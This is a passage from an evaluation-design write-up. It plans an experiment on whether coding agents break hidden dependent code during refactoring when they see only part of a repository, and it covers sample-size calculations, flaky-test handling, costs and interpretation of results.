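|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |

A small experiment can miss real breakage. If an agent's true break rate is 5%, 60 independent runs have a 4.6% chance of containing no breaks. Zero breaks in 60 runs therefore rules out rates much above 5%, but doesn't rule out 5% itself.

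Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 13 repetitions of each of 36 code-editing tasks. Depending on the model and the outcome, those 13 repetitions gave only as much information as about one to five independent runs. Repetition still helps, because single runs are noisy. In *Skip the Compressor* (2026), a second attempt at the same patch changed 8.7% to 18.9% of outcomes.

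Using the same tasks in every condition recovers some of the lost precision, since a hard task tends to be hard in all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

K is the number of runs per task in each condition, and δ is the difference to detect. The two σ² terms measure the variation between runs of the same task. The ω² term measures how much the true difference between conditions varies from task to task. Extra runs of the same tasks cannot reduce ω².

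Suppose outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the value that *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) assumes for a similar experiment. Suppose also that task difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 between conditions. For average break rates of 10% and 20%, ω² is then 0.026 and the σ² terms are 0.072 and 0.128:

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs per condition |
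|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 178 |
| 3 | 73 | 219 |
| 10 | 37 | 370 |

Three runs per task is a reasonable compromise, since every new task needs its own planted sites. Tasks from the same repository resemble each other, so the experiment needs more of them. If each repository supplies four tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 73 to about 95. I would round this up to 96 tasks from 24 repositories, with 288 runs per condition.

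These correlations are guesses, and the evaluator should replace them with estimates from a small pilot before the main experiment. This step is easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* notes that an earlier draft gave the smallest detectable difference as 4 to 5 points, when the correct calculation gives 8 to 10. The evaluator should set the sample size and the main comparison in advance, as Sam-Bodden did with the main prediction in the 70-task context study. The other comparisons need a correction for multiple tests, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply.

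### Objections to the design

A planted dependent, such as a tax report, may be too easy to find because it looks out of place, or too hard because the evaluator hid it more thoroughly than any real developer would. Before the experiment begins, experienced developers could try to pick out the planted sites from a sample of planted and real ones. If they do much better than chance, the sites need rewriting. Even with convincing sites, the experiment can measure only how the rate of hidden breakage changes when the agent sees more code. It can't measure how often such breakage occurs in ordinary work, because the evaluator chose how many sites to plant and left them without visible tests.

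Flaky tests could produce an effect as large as the one under study. If each of twelve held-back tests fails by accident 1% of the time, about 11% of correct refactorings will appear broken. Screening the tests by running them repeatedly beforehand will miss some flaky ones, since a test with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 times in a row. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether it is flaky, so reading the test may not reveal the problem either. A better rule is to count a break only if the test fails several times on the new program and passes each time on the old one.

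Both programs should run on the same machine with the network disconnected. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier findings that network access, computing resources and installing outside packages can affect tests or builds.

Using the same repositories repeatedly creates a statistical problem and a risk of contamination. Miller found that ignoring groups of related questions can make a result look three times as precise as it is, so the analysis has to treat each repository as a group. A model may also have memorized natural dependents during training. Newly planted sites avoid this problem, at least until someone publishes the tasks. Some of the 24 repositories should therefore be private, and each new round of the experiment should have new planted sites.

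The full design needs about 1,300 runs for one model: 288 each for sites supplied and the two versions of free search, and 144 each for edit files only, whole repository and the very long prompts. *RefactorPlatform*'s better-performing setups cost between $0.11 and $1.23 per task with mid-priced models. At $1.23 each, the runs would cost about $1,600, and at $10 each, about $13,000. Whole-repository runs could cost far more because the agent may have to reprocess the entire prompt at every step.

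Labor may be the larger expense. The 96 tasks need 1,152 planted sites, and at half an hour each, writing and checking them would take 576 hours. A smaller first experiment could compare only the padded free search and sites-supplied conditions, with eight planted sites per task. That would need 576 runs and 384 hours of labor.

The design also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether agents are worse than developers, who also work with partial context. It can still show whether missing code causes breakage, because it compares each agent with itself. To add a baseline, a separate group of developers could do some of the same refactorings under free search. Even 60 refactorings at four hours each would take 240 hours, and the result would depend on how well the developers already knew the code.

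### Results that would count against partial context

| Result | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents break as much with the sites supplied as under padded free search | They make mistakes in the edit itself, or fail to use code they have seen |
| Padding alone accounts for most of the breakage | Long prompts |
| Breakage rises with the number of sites, by the same amount in both conditions | More places to make a mistake |
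| Breakage falls only as much as the number of finished refactorings | Agents doing less work |
| Agents under free search open nearly every site and still break many | Trouble using what they read |

The first result would be the most damaging, but only if the estimate were precise. With just enough tasks to detect a 10-point difference, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. If the experiment found 20% breakage under free search and 19% with the sites supplied, the true reduction could still plausibly be as large as 8 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

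The same uncertainty applies to a positive result. If breakage fell from 20% to 10%, that would be good evidence that missing code causes some of it, but the share it causes could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

Comparing results across the four kinds of site would further test the cause. If partial context is the cause, supplying the code should help most with configuration names and data formats, which agents often fail to find, and little with direct calls that they already open under free search. If it helps just as much with direct calls, the prompt is probably reminding agents to check code they could already see.
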